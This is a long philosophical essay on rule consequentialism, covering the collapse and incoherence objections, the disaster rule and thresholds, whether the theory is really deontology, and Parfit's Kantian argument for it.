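An act consequentialist can accept everything in the theft calculation. Henry Sidgwick reasoned this way in the nineteenth century, and R. M. Hare developed the same approach in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Hare distinguished an intuitive level of thinking, at which people follow simple rules they have learned, from a critical level, at which they work out which rules to learn and what to do when the rules conflict. On this view, parents should teach their children not to steal, and should leave out the exception if people would misuse it. But the ten beneficial thefts are still right, and anyone who passes one up does the wrong thing.

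The calculation cannot settle the dispute between rule consequentialism and the two-level view, because on both views people should live by the rules it favours.

There are practical differences, though. Hooker points out that act consequentialism is individualist about decision procedures, because it holds that each person should use whichever procedure would do the most good if that person adopted it. Suppose Jack would misuse the exception about stealing 5% of the time, and Jill only 1%. If nobody else's behaviour depends on what they do, the act consequentialist should want Jill to learn the exception and Jack not to. A rule consequentialist gives everyone the same code. In practice, Hare and most other act consequentialists ignore such differences between people and recommend much the same rules to everybody.

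On the two-level view, a good upbringing may also lead to right action less often than one might expect. Hooker imagines two decision procedures, each of which leads to 1,000 acts. Under the first, 990 acts have the best possible results and the other ten are disastrous. Under the second, all 1,000 fall slightly short of the best. The second may well do more good overall, in which case an act consequentialist should recommend it. But then someone who follows it perfectly will act wrongly every time. This is consistent, as the act consequentialist will say, but it leaves very little use for the word "wrong."

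Another difference concerns secrecy. Sidgwick thought a utilitarian probably ought not to spread his doctrine too widely, because most people would apply it badly. Smart respected Sidgwick's reasons but disagreed, because he thought the hydrogen bomb was a greater danger than the divorce rate, and that governments would behave better if they asked what was best for humanity instead of insisting on their rights. Rule consequentialists usually hold that a moral code must be one everybody could know about, so they cannot keep the true standard of right and wrong for a few experts.

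The two-level view seems right about the sailor. He uses the almanack only to find out where he is, so he has no reason to trust it over a better method. Moral rules are different because other people rely on them, as Harsanyi's neighbour relies on being paid. But this does not show that Smart must give the money to the jockey club, since his friend is dead and nobody else is relying on him.

### Whether a single act is what we choose

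Lyons and Smart both assume that we should compare single acts. In *Rule Consequentialism Makes Sense After All* (2011), the economist Tyler Cowen questions this, arguing that the collapse argument depends on a hidden assumption about what is feasible. When we ask what is the best thing I could do, we compare the actual world with others I could bring about. In one I steal once and am otherwise unchanged, and in another I become a person who steals whenever it seems to do more good. Cowen thinks that feasibility is a matter of degree, as he also argued in *The Importance of Defining the Feasible Set* (2007), and that there is no obvious point at which a change becomes too big to count as an option. So it is just as legitimate to choose among bundles of acts as among single acts.

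Cowen cites a 1977 article on government policy by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. But once people have built there, the government's best option is to build expensive flood defences. People who expect the government to do whatever is best at the time will therefore build. The government would get a better result if it could commit itself to a rule against building defences, even though it would want to break the rule as soon as there were houses to protect. Better calculation would not solve this problem, because it comes from choosing case by case.

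Cowen's argument weakens the objection but does not establish rule consequentialism. If single acts have no special status, neither does a code for everybody in every new generation. I could equally well choose a policy for myself for the coming year. His argument is also more convincing about some choices than others. Many people could not steal occasionally and remain otherwise honest, so they are choosing between habits. But Smart expected that breaking his promise would only slightly weaken his habit of keeping promises. If he was right, he could give the money to the hospital and change almost nothing else.

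### The disaster rule

The charge of rule worship is most damaging when a lot is at stake. A person who let a city burn down because he had promised to be somewhere else would be worshipping a rule. Richard Brandt and Brad Hooker answer that the ideal code contains the disaster rule, so anyone who breaks a promise to save the city is following the code. This exception needs a justification like any other, and it has one, because disasters are rare and usually easy to recognise, and ignoring them does great harm.

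The disaster rule might seem to bring act consequentialism back. Hooker replies that a commitment to prevent disasters is very different from a commitment to do the most good. An act consequentialist will tell a lie whenever it would have even slightly better results. Someone who accepts the disaster rule will lie only to prevent something terrible. (Hooker allows for an extremely rare exception, in which the truth would lead to a result just bad enough to count as a disaster, and a lie to one just short of it.)

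On Woodard's account, the disaster rule marks the point where the ordinary reason to prevent harm outweighs other reasons. If the rule instead supplied a new kind of reason, then as the harm increased, one kind of reason to prevent it would replace another at exactly the point where it became right to break a promise, and that coincidence would need explaining. A single reason that gets stronger avoids this problem. Woodard denies that rule consequentialism then collapses into act consequentialism, because the reason to prevent harm, though always present, need not always outweigh the others. Ross's duty of beneficence is always present too, and nobody considers Ross an act consequentialist.

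But the disaster rule does not fully answer Smart, who objected to a failure to prevent "some avoidable misery", since most misery falls short of disaster. As Woollard reports, the philosopher Richard Arneson asked a similar question in 2005. If it is irrational and wrong to follow a code when the result is a disaster, why is it all right when the result is a near disaster? The rule consequentialist can only repeat that people would misuse an exception for near disasters. That is a reason not to teach them the exception, but it does not explain why someone who is certain he is not misusing it should hold back.

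David Copp tries to answer this in *The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted* (2020). He argues that rule consequentialism should be seen as a "second-order" theory about the nature and point of morality, which could help us choose among views such as act consequentialism and deontology, rather than as a rival to them. For Copp, the point of morality is to enable people to live together with little conflict, meet their needs and cooperate. Someone who keeps a promise when breaking it would do more good is then not failing by his own standards, because he never aimed to produce the most good. This explains how a person can follow rules without worshipping them. But such a theory might support act consequentialism. If a society of infallible people would cooperate best by judging every act by its results, Copp's theory would seem to require them to do so.

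### Disasters that never stop

The disaster rule could also make rule consequentialism collapse into act consequentialism when it comes to charity. Innocent people are always starving somewhere, and most people in rich countries could save some of them by giving more money away. With no limit, the rule would require donors to keep giving until they were poor themselves, which is roughly what act consequentialism requires. Hooker's lifetime limit on sacrifice is meant to prevent this.

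Robert Noggle objected in 2009 that this limit is too crude. Suppose Alice has already given as much as Hooker requires, and then walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond. She could save the child and would only get her clothes muddy. On Hooker's view she has done enough and may walk on, which almost nobody will accept.

Woollard suggests replacing the single limit with a duty to contribute regularly to people in continuing need and a duty to make substantial sacrifices in a crisis in which one is personally involved. Personal involvement depends on such things as being nearby, having met the victim and being the only person who can help. Alice has to save the child however much she has given to charity, but she does not have to empty her bank account for people far away. This seems better than Hooker's version. It is also easy to teach, because people already feel more strongly about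 a victim in front of them. So the ideal code again stays less demanding than act consequentialism, because it is hard to teach people to ignore their own interests.

### How many Londoners make a disaster

Rule consequentialists have to say what counts as a disaster. Kahn (2013), in *Rule consequentialism and disasters*, argues that every plausible moral theory needs something like a disaster rule, so if the word "disaster" is vague, that is a problem for all of them. But he does not think it is vague. In his example, a demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie, and he should still lie if the number is 7,999,999. We can go on removing people one at a time, but at some point, Kahn says, there will be too few victims for a disaster.

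Under Kahn's test for finding that point, a situation is a disaster if allowing everyone to break a rule in such situations, when there is no other way to prevent the harm, would do more good on balance than not allowing it. The test should give a yes or no answer for each number of Londoners.

Woollard replies that Kahn treats "disaster" as having a single meaning, although for Hooker what counts as a disaster depends on the rule in question. Lying to Harriet is such a small wrong that preventing the torture of a single Londoner would justify it. The case is puzzling only if John must do something much worse, such as cutting off Harriet's finger.

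Woollard's more important objection is that Kahn's test ignores how hard a code is to teach. A code with an exact number for every rule and every situation would be very hard to remember and also hard to believe. Children would have to learn, for example, that there is an enormous moral difference between 40 victims and 39, but none between 39 and 38. Woollard compares this with a code on which pain matters more or less if it happens on a Tuesday. People would want to know what was special about Tuesdays, and they would not be satisfied to hear that the ideal code treats them differently.

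Exact numbers are sometimes worth teaching. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is useful because drivers need a clear rule every day and courts have to treat them fairly. But hardly anybody will ever have to choose between Harriet's finger and a group of Londoners. Woollard concludes that the best code probably leaves the boundary vague, so that in the hardest cases breaking the rule is neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden. She suggests that blaming people for their choice might then be inappropriate, though they should feel a certain kind of regret.

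Woollard is not entirely sure that a rule consequentialist may argue this way. The ideal code is supposed to determine which distinctions matter, so it seems circular to choose the code partly by which distinctions people find arbitrary. But it is a psychological fact that children find some rules baffling, and Hooker's theory already accounts for how easily children learn rules. The argument seems legitimate as long as the bafflement does not come from a moral code they have already learned.

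Both Kahn and Woollard say that a disaster is whatever the ideal code treats as one, so the disaster rule is less reassuring than it first appears. Woollard mentions the possibility that people could not be brought to care about those living in the far future. If so, the ideal code might give their welfare little weight, and a catastrophe that affected only them might not count as a disaster. Rule consequentialists could add a separate "escape clause" for such cases, but they would need another account of disaster to say when it applied.

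### The disaster rule and the deontological threshold

Threshold deontologists and rule consequentialists both allow a moral rule to be broken when enough is at stake. They can agree that John may lie to save one Londoner but may not kill Harriet to save two. They disagree about what determines how much must be at stake.

This difference helps the rule consequentialist answer the charge that any threshold is arbitrary. Suppose a society has to decide how many lives must be at stake before killing an innocent person is permissible, and that we could estimate the effects of teaching three different answers over a century. The figures are invented.

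| Lives that must be at stake | Net lives saved in real emergencies | Lives lost through mistakes and false excuses | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 700 | −400 |
| 50 | 200 | 60 | +140 |
| 500 | 120 | 10 | +110 |

Of these three answers, 50 does the most good, and the deaths from mistakes and false excuses explain why the best threshold is nearer to 50 than to 5. Ellis wanted threshold deontologists to give this kind of reason. The figures do not show that 50 is better than 45 or 60. Real estimates would be much rougher, and as Woollard's argument suggests, people would probably learn something like "a great many lives" anyway.

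Rule consequentialists can also deal with the case in which police trick a man into moving close to a bomb so that enough people are in danger to justify torture. A code that allowed this would encourage officials to endanger people whenever they were short of the required number. It would be better to teach that nobody can gain permission to do something terrible by putting more lives at risk.

The results of teaching different lines can explain roughly where a threshold should be, but this may not be the deontologist's threshold. Suppose that people in one country panic easily and often imagine emergencies. The mistakes column in the table will be longer, and the best line to teach them may be 5,000 lives. In another country, where people are calm and scrupulous, it may be ten. Hooker avoids having two codes by choosing one for everybody, but that code would still change if people everywhere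 became calmer.

A threshold deontologist can also take panic into account, by advising nervous people to stay well clear of the threshold. But for him the threshold depends on how serious it is to kill an innocent person and on what is at stake for the people who could be saved. If he thinks it takes fifty lives to justify killing someone, he has no reason to lower the figure just because people have become better at recognising emergencies. A rule consequentialist would, and if people became reliable enough, she might have to lower it to five.

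## Whether rule consequentialism is a form of deontology

Rule consequentialists can avoid collapse by keeping the ideal code simple, but a simple code will forbid some acts that would have the best results. Rajczi's *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Card, in which a judge can prevent a riot by convicting an innocent man. Suppose the riot would fall short of a disaster, so the ideal code requires the judge to acquit, but convicting the man would do more good. The rule consequentialist then tells the judge to follow a rule she chose for its good results, even though following it in this case has worse results than breaking it.

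Philosophers call this the incoherence objection. It is close to Smart's complaint about rule-worship, but that was about people who follow a rule without a good reason, whereas this is about whether the theory contradicts itself. Rajczi takes a careful version from Eric Wiland, which goes roughly like this:

1. The good (well-being, for example) is the only thing that is valuable in itself.
2. This is why the right rules are the ones that would produce the most good.
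3. An act is right if those rules require it.
4. Some acts that the rules require produce less good than an alternative would.

These claims do not formally contradict each other. But Wiland says it seems "rather arbitrary", and almost "incoherent", to judge rules by the good they produce and then refuse to judge acts in the same way. To get a contradiction, a critic has to add that people should always do whatever produces the most good. The dispute is about whether rule consequentialists have to accept this.

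### Hooker's reply

Hooker thinks they do not. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he considers, as one possibility, that the person who follows the rules has a hidden commitment to maximising the good. But she might instead want to act in a way that she can defend impartially. She might believe that following impartially justified rules is defensible in this way, and that rule consequentialism gives the best account of which rules those are. A judge with these beliefs can consistently acquit the innocent man, because maximising the good was never his aim.

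The other possibility is that the commitment is part of the theory. Hooker replies that the theory makes only two claims, that we should select rules solely by their consequences and that these rules determine which acts are wrong. Neither claim implies that each person should do as much good as possible.

This is a good reply, but it works better for some rule consequentialists than for others. Someone who starts from the idea that only results matter, and adopts rules because they produce better results, comes very close to accepting the extra claim. Hooker admits that his defence is less convincing for such a person. Hooker himself argues for the theory mainly on the grounds that it fits our moral convictions, so he does not need to assume that only results matter.

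### Card's dilemma

Arneson (2005), in *Sophisticated rule consequentialism*, still objects that the theory justifies acts by appeal to the good and then sometimes forbids us to bring the good about. Hooker can answer that the theory appeals to the good only to justify rules, which in turn justify acts. But if nobody has to care about maximising the good, it is harder to see why anyone should accept a theory that selects rules by how much good they do. Law (1999), in *Rule-Consequentialism's Dilemma*, accepts that Hooker escapes the original objection but argues that his appeal to moral convictions does not solve this problem of motivation.

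Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, presents the problem as a dilemma. If only the good has value in itself, the theory approves of the acquittal even though a conviction would have been better by its own standard of value, and Card thinks this makes it inconsistent. If something else makes up for the shortfall, such as the acquittal's agreement with our moral convictions, the theory is consistent but relies on a kind of ultimate value that is not consequentialist. Card calls the resulting theory "desperately unmotivated" as a form of consequentialism. He finds a hint of the second view in Hooker's tie-breaking rule, which favours the code closest to conventional morality.

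Hooker (2007), in *Rule-consequentialism and Internal Consistency*, answers that agreement with our convictions is something we want from a moral theory, not a value that the theory tells people to promote. An astronomer may prefer the simpler of two theories without thinking that simplicity affects how the planets move. Hooker likewise uses our convictions to decide which theory to believe, and they add nothing to the value of the acquittal. The tie-breaking rule does not help Card either, since Hooker defended it by arguing that large social changes tend to have unexpected bad effects.

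This seems to me a complete answer to the charge that Hooker secretly values agreement with convictions.

 It does not explain what reason the judge has to acquit.

### What reason the judge has

Rajczi restates the objection in terms of moral reasons. Suppose that one act, M, would produce the most good, but the ideal code requires a different act, R. Rule consequentialists think a code is better if it produces more good, which suggests that we have reason to produce good, and more reason to produce more of it. If so, we have more moral reason to do M than R, but the theory requires R. Hooker's reply does not remove this problem, because the preference for more good is part of the theory, whatever argument led someone to accept it.

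Rajczi considers several ways to avoid this problem. Adding equality to well-being as a second good does not help, because we would also have more reason to do whatever produced more equality. Rule consequentialists might instead start from the equal value of persons, as Bentham, Mill and other consequentialists arguably did. If the value of persons gives us reason to promote their well-being, there is again more reason to do M. If it gives us reason not to hurt or deceive them, the ideal code may happen to require the same, but this coincidence would not show that the way to value people is to follow the rules that would do the most good if everyone accepted them.

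Hooker's idea of acting defensibly does not settle the question either. Rawls and Scanlon also offer impartial principles, and we cannot have decisive reason to follow all of them when they conflict. The rule consequentialist has to say that her principles are the correct ones, which means that we have decisive moral reason to follow the ideal code.

A rule consequentialist can say that there is a reason to follow the rules that produce the most well-being, and offer no further justification. Rajczi thinks the resulting theory is coherent but puzzling. If somebody asks why he should not take another person's things, most of us would answer that the owner matters as much as he does and would be worse off. This rule consequentialist can answer only that there is a reason to follow the rules. She also cannot explain why the right rules are those that produce the most well-being rather than the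 most of something else. Smart compared her position to picking a man to play cricket for Australia because all his brothers had played.

Rajczi concludes that the objection reveals real drawbacks but does not refute the theory, and that we should weigh these drawbacks against those of its rivals. This seems fair, since every theory must leave something unexplained. But a rule consequentialist who accepts the drawbacks sounds rather like Ross. She says that people have a moral reason to follow certain rules, and that this reason does not come from the good they would do by following them on a particular occasion. So we may wonder whether she is still a consequentialist.

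### The rubber duck

Frances Howard-Snyder (1993), in *Rule Consequentialism is a Rubber Duck*, argues that rule consequentialism is really a form of deontology. She thinks its name is misleading in the same way as "rubber duck", since a rubber duck is not a duck.

The argument depends on the difference between common and distinct aims. Buckland describes a long-standing project of defining deontology entirely by its agent-relativity, and so by the distinct aims it gives people. Suppose that Abe can keep his promise, or break it and thereby get Bert and Carl to keep theirs. If everyone shares the aim that people should keep as many promises as possible, Abe should break his. But the ideal code will tell people to keep their own promises, not to increase the total number kept, because nobody could rely on a promise that the promiser would break whenever this led other people to keep more of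 theirs.

So rule consequentialism gives Abe, Bert and Carl distinct aims. It also contains constraints, since Abe may not break his promise even to prevent two similar breaches. If a consequentialist theory must give everyone the same aim, rule consequentialism is not consequentialist, and its constraints make it a form of deontology.

Hooker replied in 1994 that definitions of this kind fit only act consequentialism, because many philosophers thought rule consequentialism was the weaker theory and had act consequentialism in mind when they defined the whole family. He prefers a broader definition. In his encyclopedia entry, a theory is consequentialist if it assesses acts, or other things such as character traits, practices and institutions, solely by how good their consequences are. A theory that assesses rules in this way, and assesses acts by those rules, therefore qualifies.

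Hooker is right that Howard-Snyder's conclusion follows almost immediately from her definition, but the same is true of his conclusion and his own definition. To choose between the two definitions, we need a reason to think that one difference between moral theories matters more than the other.

### The boundary redrawn

McNaughton and Rawling once used agent-relativity to separate deontology from consequentialism, but they changed their minds because of theories like Hooker's. In *On Defending Deontology* (1998), they instead separate the two by whether a theory appeals to agent-neutral value to justify its moral system.

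They explain why neutral value is so important with what they call the consequentialist vacuum cleaner. Suppose a deontologist objects that act consequentialism does not respect persons. The act consequentialist can agree that disrespect is very bad and conclude that there should be as little of it as possible. She will then treat one person disrespectfully to prevent two others from being treated the same way. The consequentialist can add any value the deontologist proposes to the list of things to promote, and the constraint disappears. To keep the constraint, the deontologist has to deny that what is right depends only on how much value an act produces.

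A rule consequentialist keeps the constraint in a different way. McNaughton and Rawling ask us to rank possible worlds by their value and consider those in which people generally accept some set of moral rules. Let R be the rules that people accept in the best of these worlds. Rule consequentialism tells us to obey R, except in unusual circumstances. There may be better worlds in which nobody treats R as binding, perhaps because people always do the best thing without it. But we have so little chance of reaching such a world that we can expect more good if we accept R.

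A deontologist whose constraints happen to be exactly the rules in R will agree with the rule consequentialist that people should obey these rules and not try to maximise obedience to them. The rule consequentialist will say this is because aiming directly at the best outcome is a poor way to get good outcomes, while the deontologist will say it is because good outcomes are not the only thing that determines what is right.

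McNaughton and Rawling call the rule consequentialist's constraints "ersatz". Accepting them is good only as a means, and only in some possible worlds. A deontologist thinks that a constraint against killing holds in every world, just as a consequentialist who values pleasure thinks that pleasure is good in every world. People can affect how much pleasure there is, but not whether it is good. Likewise, they can obey or break a constraint, but not create or abolish it.

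Their description needs a small correction to fit Hooker. They say that we institute the rules to achieve a goal, which suggests that a rule binds people because somebody has adopted it. But Hooker's ideal code applies even to people who have never heard of it. His constraints are ersatz because they depend on what would happen if people accepted them.

The boundary would also disappear if deontologists could justify constraints by their value. Thomas Nagel, drawing on Warren Quinn and Frances Kamm, tried to do this by arguing that suffering certain harms is bad for people, and that it is a further evil if inflicting those harms on them is permissible. On his view, people are better off if they are inviolable, meaning that nobody may violate them even to prevent a larger number of violations. He took this to support the conclusion that they are in fact inviolable.

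McNaughton and Rawling object that something isn't true just because it would be good. A world without suffering would be good, but there is plenty of suffering. They add that people might suffer more violations under a morality that made them inviolable, because decent people would have fewer ways to stop violators. If the case for constraints requires the value of inviolability to outweigh those extra violations, it might fail, and deontologists should not want constraints to depend on that comparison.

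Nagel could avoid the objection about extra violations by saying that no number of them could outweigh inviolability, but he would still have to explain how the value of a right shows that the right exists. He admitted that this was a curious type of argument. Without a better argument, McNaughton and Rawling's boundary stands, and rule consequentialism falls on the consequentialist side.

### Restating deontology as consequentialism

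Other philosophers have moved the boundary in the opposite direction by turning theories with many constraints into forms of act consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* contrasts this project with rule consequentialism, which also tries to bring utilitarianism closer to ordinary moral opinion. Rule utilitarians keep the utilitarian ranking of outcomes but stop judging acts directly by their outcomes, while consequentializers still judge acts by their outcomes but change the ranking.

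A consequentialist could also imitate threshold deontology this way, by giving extra weight to her own wrongs. Abe, for example, can rank keeping his promise above getting Bert and Carl to keep theirs, because he has a special responsibility for his own promises.

*Consequentializing Constraints* (Portmore 2021) defends a theory of this kind, which Portmore calls agent-relative consequentialism. An act is permissible if and only if no alternative has a prospect that the agent ought to prefer, where a prospect is the set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Portmore contrasts this with Robert Nozick's side-constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any aim, including the aim of breaking the same constraint less often.

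One of Portmore's examples shows how similar the verdicts can be. Paola can spin a wheel that is certain to save 499 people but has a 50% chance of killing an innocent bystander, Aditya. Suppose a side-constraint forbids taking a chance n of murdering someone unless this saves at least n × 1,000 lives. Here n is 0.5, so Paola must not spin the wheel, because she would save fewer than 500 people. Suppose instead that there is no side-constraint, but Paola ought to care as much about not committing a murder as about saving 1,000 lives. A 50% chance of murder then counts as much as 500 lives, so she ought to prefer not to spin.

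Both theories support this verdict, but on Nozick's approach Paola should aim not to murder because murder is forbidden, while on Portmore's murder is forbidden because of what she ought to aim at.

James Dreier and others think that such differences are unimportant. They argue that two theories that give the same verdicts in every possible case differ only in notation, like the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. But the fact that a theory can be restated in this way shows little, because such restatements are easy to produce. We could restate utilitarianism in Kantian terms by declaring that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure, but this would not make utilitarianism a Kantian theory.

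We can restate rule consequentialism in the same way, as a form of act consequentialism that ranks every outcome in which I follow the ideal code above every outcome in which I break it. But my only reason for adopting this odd ranking would be that the code does the most good according to an ordinary ranking that everyone shares, so the restated theory gives the right verdicts without explaining them.

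Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, rejects Portmore's use of the word "consequentialism". He holds that consequentialism must rank things from a neutral perspective, so that the same good matters for everyone. He notes that the doctrine appeared in the mid-twentieth century as a generalisation of utilitarianism, and that happiness is a neutral good. He also thinks his definition contrasts consequentialism more sharply with other theories. If any kind of value were allowed, someone who aims to show respect himself, however much disrespect this leads to elsewhere, would count as a consequentialist.

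Pettit lists rule consequentialism as a form of consequentialism that rivals act consequentialism. This fits his broad description, on which a consequentialist can rank things other than acts, such as institutions. It does not fit his narrower statement that a choice is right because it promotes neutral good better than the alternatives, since the judge's acquittal does not promote neutral good better than the alternatives. To count Hooker as a consequentialist, Pettit has to let neutral value determine what is right through the rules.

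The table compares four theories by three features that philosophers have used to define consequentialism.

| Theory | Gives everyone the same aim | Justifies its requirements by neutral value | Judges each act by a ranking of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act consequentialism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule consequentialism | No | Yes | No |
| Portmore's theory | No | No | Yes |
| Nozick's side-constraints | No | No | No |

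Howard-Snyder's argument relies on the first of these features, McNaughton and Rawling's on agent-neutral value, and Portmore's on the ranking of outcomes. Hooker and Portmore both end up with constraints, but Hooker does so by giving up the idea that acts are judged by ranking their outcomes, and Portmore by giving up agent-neutral value.

### What turns on the label

The ideal code forbids the judge to convict whether we classify rule consequentialism as consequentialist or deontological, and Rajczi's question about the judge's reason is equally hard to answer either way.

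The label affects which arguments rule consequentialists can use. Philippa Foot thought that utilitarianism is compelling largely because of the idea that we should never prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one, and that the move to rules is disappointing because it abandons this idea. Rule consequentialists tell the judge to bring about the worse state of affairs, so they can't use that idea to recommend their theory. Calling the theory consequentialist is misleading if it suggests that the theory inherits the appeal of doing as much good as possible.

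It would be more misleading to call rule consequentialism deontology, because this hides the reason for its rules. In Transplant, a deontologist and a rule consequentialist both forbid the surgeon to kill the young man or to decide by working out which choice would save more lives. They would also forbid him to kill one patient to prevent other surgeons from killing five. The deontologist can explain all this by what the surgeon owes the young man. The rule consequentialist explains it by the harm that would follow if people accepted a code that let surgeons kill patients or decide by such calculations. For her, even the ban on maximising case by case must be justified by its results.

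Hooker's reliance on moral convictions does not change this. He uses our convictions as evidence that rule consequentialism is true, but the theory holds that a rule is binding because of the good that would come from accepting it. Someone could accept the same code for a different reason. Scanlon applies something like Kagan's distinction between factors and foundations to utilitarianism, and notes that a person might accept utilitarian requirements because reasonable people would agree to them. Rajczi thinks that a consequentialist in the traditional sense must also be one about foundations. By that standard, a person who followed the ideal code because everyone could rationally agree to it would not be a rule consequentialist, even though the rules would be the same.

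## Parfit's argument that Kantian ethics leads to rule consequentialism

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that Kantians should follow the ideal code because everyone could rationally agree to it, not because of the good it does. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that Kant's universal law test, once we repair it, selects the rules whose acceptance would have the best results. He said, in a phrase he took from Mill, that Kantians and consequentialists have been climbing the same mountain on opposite sides. He had already given a version of the argument in his Berkeley lectures, *What We Could Rationally Will* (Parfit 2002).

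### Repairing Kant's test

Kant asks whether I could will my maxim as a universal law. Parfit thinks this is an excellent question to ask about pollution or overfishing, but that it gives the wrong answer in other cases. Each polluter does only trivial harm, but nobody could rationally will that everyone pollute, because they would suffer too.

One problem with Kant's universal law test is that some maxims are wrong to act on only some of the time. Parfit imagines an egoist whose maxim is "do whatever would be best for me". He cannot will this as a universal law, so the test implies that he acts wrongly whenever he follows it, even when he pays his debts to protect his reputation or saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. These acts may deserve no admiration, but they are not wrong. Parfit concludes that we should judge what a person intentionally does rather than the general policy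 behind it.

The other problem is more serious. A white hotel owner in the age of segregation who turns away black guests could will that every hotel owner do the same, since they already do and this suits him. He could also will that everyone, including the people he turns away, believe that this is right. Parfit argues that Kantians cannot reply that it would be irrational to will this because segregation is wrong, since the test is supposed to tell us what is wrong. Similarly, rich people who give nothing to the poor could will that all rich people do the same.

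Parfit considers several ways to make the test impartial. Thomas Nagel suggests that the hotel owner should imagine being in everyone's position. This is hard to do, and Rawls objected that it encourages us to treat a burden on one person as if a benefit to another made up for it. Rawls would have people choose principles without knowing who they are. Harsanyi would have them assume an equal chance of being anyone, which would lead them to maximise average well-being. To avoid this, Rawls stipulates that they know no probabilities, and argues that they should then make the worst-off people as well off as possible. Parfit answers that an equal chance would make them just as impartial, and that Rawls's argument leads to absurd choices outside the basic institutions of society. Suppose that doctors can let Green live to 25 and a thousand other people to 80, or let Green live to 26 and the others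 to only 30. Rawls's reasoning favours the second option, in which Green gains one year and the others lose 50,000 years between them.

Parfit's solution, which he owes to Scanlon, is that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. He calls this view Kantian contractualism. The hotel owner's principle fails this test because the people he turns away have strong reasons not to will that everyone accept it.

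In Parfit's version, each person separately imagines that she alone chooses the principles everyone will accept, and she knows who she is and how each choice would affect her. Because nobody bargains, the rich cannot use their greater power to get better terms. Suppose that some people have to divide goods that nobody owns or has a special claim to, and that the total benefit is the same however they divide them. Parfit thinks that equal shares is the only principle everyone could rationally choose, because nobody could rationally choose a principle that gave her less. A woman might generously give up part of her own share, but she would have no reason to choose a principle that gave all women smaller shares.

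### The argument in steps

Parfit's argument also relies on his view that we have personal reasons to care especially about ourselves and the people we love, and impartial reasons to care about everybody. When the two conflict, we often have sufficient reason to act on either, meaning that either choice would be rational and neither is rationally required. He holds that one outcome is better than another if everyone has more reason to want it from an impartial point of view.

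With these assumptions, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
2. People who know the relevant facts could rationally will whatever they have sufficient reason to will.
3. There are some principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
4. From an impartial point of view, everyone has most reason to will that everyone accept these principles.
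5. Nobody's personal reasons are strong enough to make this choice irrational.
6. So everyone has sufficient reason to will that everyone accept the principles with the best results.
7. There are no principles with significantly worse results that everyone has sufficient reason to will.
8. So only the principles with the best results pass the test, and everyone ought to follow them.

Parfit defends the seventh step by pointing out that if a code has much worse results than the best one, some people will do much worse under it. These people have both personal and impartial reasons to reject it.

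The conclusion is a form of rule consequentialism. It isn't necessarily utilitarian, because people may have impartial reasons to want benefits to go to the worst off. It also doesn't support act consequentialism. A society of convinced act consequentialists would probably fare worse than one with more ordinary moral beliefs, so some people could not rationally will that everyone accept act consequentialism.

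Parfit assumes that everyone accepts the principles, whereas Hooker chooses a code by the consequences of about 90% of people accepting it. *Climb every mountain?* (2009) argues that this assumption is one place where Parfit's argument goes wrong, because a plausible rule consequentialism has to consider every level of acceptance.

### Giving up one's life for strangers

The fifth step may seem obviously false, because any code will be very bad for some people, and it is not clear that they could rationally choose it.

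Parfit believes that impartial reasons are always sufficient. He thinks I could rationally give up my life to save two strangers, and that someone in a lifeboat could rationally consent to rescuers leaving her to die so that they could save five others. Many people will doubt this. If a mother has small children who depend on her, perhaps it would be a mistake for her to die for two strangers.

But the argument can work without such a strong claim. Suppose that a person has reason to give a stranger's well-being only a millionth of the weight she gives her own. In one of Parfit's cases, a rich person can give up $10,000 so that the worst-off people in the world receive a thousand billion dollars, a hundred million times what she loses. Even divided by a million, the benefit is a hundred times her loss. The case is less strange than it sounds, since a voter faces a similar choice in a referendum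 on whether a hundred million rich people should each pay $10,000.

Choosing a moral code for everybody, now and in the future, involves even larger numbers. Parfit imagines a woman called Blue, who knows that she and the people she loves will die young if she chooses the best principles, and that several million people will die young if she chooses the principles that would be best for her. If she gives each stranger a millionth of the weight she gives herself, a million strangers count as much as she does. If she and four people she loves as much as herself would die, five million strangers would balance the loss. Parfit thinks she could rationally choose the strangers' lives over hers, though he does not think she has to.

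To reject this, Parfit says, we would have to claim that some people have no reason to care even slightly about the suffering and deaths of strangers. That isn't quite right, because someone might think we have a reason to care about each stranger but that these reasons do not add up without limit. Still, it would be surprising if Blue could not rationally die to save several million people. Soldiers and rescuers have died to save far fewer, and we do not usually think they were irrational.

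However, the numbers support Parfit's argument only when two codes have very different results. If one code would save only fifty more lives than another over all of history, Blue may not have sufficient reason to choose it. Parfit therefore allows that codes with nearly the best results can also pass the test. He does not think this matters much, but threshold deontologists might. If codes that set the threshold for killing at 40 lives and at 60 lives have nearly the same results, we may not be able to use the test to choose between them.

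Willing that everyone accept a rule also differs from following it oneself. Suppose that the best code includes a strict rule about quarantine, and that Blue's child will die unless she breaks it. When she imagined choosing for everyone, millions of lives were at stake, but now there may be only one stranger whom she might infect. *Sufficient Reasons to Act Wrongly* points to this mismatch in the theory between Parfit's test, which concerns what everyone could will, and his account of reasons, which concerns what the agent has reason to do.

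*Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism* (Portmore 2017) uses a mismatch of this kind to pose a dilemma for Parfit. Portmore argues that rule consequentialism sometimes requires acts that we do not have sufficient reason to do. Parfit must then either reject rule consequentialism or admit that morality is less important than he thought, because people would sometimes have decisive reason to act wrongly. The dilemma does not refute any of steps 2 to 7, but it makes the first step less attractive. It is hard to see why Blue should be bound by a principle just because she could have rationally chosen it in a situation so different from her own.

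### Setting aside beliefs about wrongness

A deontologist might object to a much earlier step in the argument. She may think that nobody could rationally will that everyone accept a code that allows wrong acts, however good its results.

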